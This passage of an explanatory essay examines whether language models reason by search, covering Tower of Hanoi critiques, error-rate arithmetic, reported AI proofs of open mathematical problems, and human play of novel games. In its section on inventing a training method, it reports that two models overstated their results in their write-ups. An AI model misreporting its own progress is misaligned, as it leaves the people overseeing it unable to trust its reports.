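Critics replied that the test measured other things besides reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that some puzzles of another type had no solution, and that the models had limited room to write out their answers. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calculates that a list of 8,191 moves, at about eight tokens per move, takes some 65,500 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could typically write.

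This doesn't explain the whole collapse, because *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) puts the sharp decline at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,000 tokens. Small errors are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability

pᵐ

With p = 0.99, this is 93% for three disks, 8% for eight disks and 0.003% for ten. So a model could collapse in this way even with the same grasp of the puzzle at every size.

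The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search. It is a famous puzzle with a known solution method, and supplying the method did not prevent the collapse. The large versions require thousands of routine steps without a mistake. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of such puzzles, puts the best strategy in the prompt and scores the choice of each move separately from the model's record of the resulting position.

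Khan and colleagues also tested models on a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. With text alone, the reasoning model o4-mini sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. When it could write and run programs, it solved a version with 20 pairs. Its first plan failed in simulation, so it found another. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, had the same tool but carried out a faulty plan without detecting the error. This evidence comes from a few conversations, but it shows o4-mini searching deliberately, using a check on candidate plans that did not depend on its own judgement.

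Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, propose a stricter standard for reasoning, which is that a model can solve problems whose simplest solutions are more complex than any in its training data. They allow complexity to be measured by the number of steps or by the length of the shortest description. These measures can give very different results. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solution for thirteen disks has over a thousand times as many moves as the one for three, but the same few lines of code generate both.

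### Proofs that nobody had stored

An open problem in mathematics avoids the difficulty of measuring how closely a question resembles the training data, because no model can have stored a proof that nobody has found. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

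In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These results rule out the strict form of the table-lookup view for the systems as a whole, because the answers were not in any table. They are also strong evidence for the fifth step, since the systems went far beyond any finished answer they had learned. But they do not show that the search was independent of what the models had stored. The models may have combined known techniques, and the origin of the method in the Navier–Stokes case is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after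 hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Simple arithmetic shows why so many attempts can succeed where one would fail. If a single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea, 10,000 independent attempts have a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000

or about 63%. If the model would never produce the idea, no number of attempts is enough, just as AlphaGo Zero's search can't find a move it never tries. Large numbers of attempts are also useless unless something can pick out the successful one. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, and it will reject a wrong one however convincing it looks. The final test then does not inherit the network's errors, unlike the learned values that misled KataGo and MuZero.

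### Inventing a training method

In most research, checking an idea is slower and less certain. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI systems that would match a recent human one. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. Of the two that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

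Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. This fits the idea that stored knowledge limits what a search can find. But the newer models may also have been more capable in general, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing the method from the effect of being better at research.

The difference from the proofs may be partly due to the quality of the checks. An experiment costs money and gives a noisy result, which the model has to interpret itself. The overstated write-ups suggest that the models judged their own progress poorly, which would also make it hard for them to tell which ideas were worth pursuing. A single task and a few models are not enough to test this explanation.

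### How people play new games

The idea that a thinker falls back on careful search when habit fails is often based on people. In a series of experiments, more than 1,000 participants played or judged 121 two-player strategy board games, almost all new to them. Their choices were systematic from the first game, and they could sensibly judge how fair or fun a game would be before playing it.

A model without deep search accounted for people's behaviour. It simulates a few likely continuations, looks only a short way ahead, and favours moves that seem to lead towards the goal. Looking less far ahead greatly reduces the number of sequences to consider. On an empty 7 × 7 board where players take turns placing a piece, there are 49 possible first moves, but 49 × 48 × 47 = 110,544 ways to play the first three.

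MuZero also learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go, when Hamrick and colleagues limited its search during training to two steps ahead. People facing a new game seem to deliberate by briefly simulating play, guided by the goal and by quick judgements about which moves are plausible. If nobody has taught them the game, those judgements most likely come from experience with other games.
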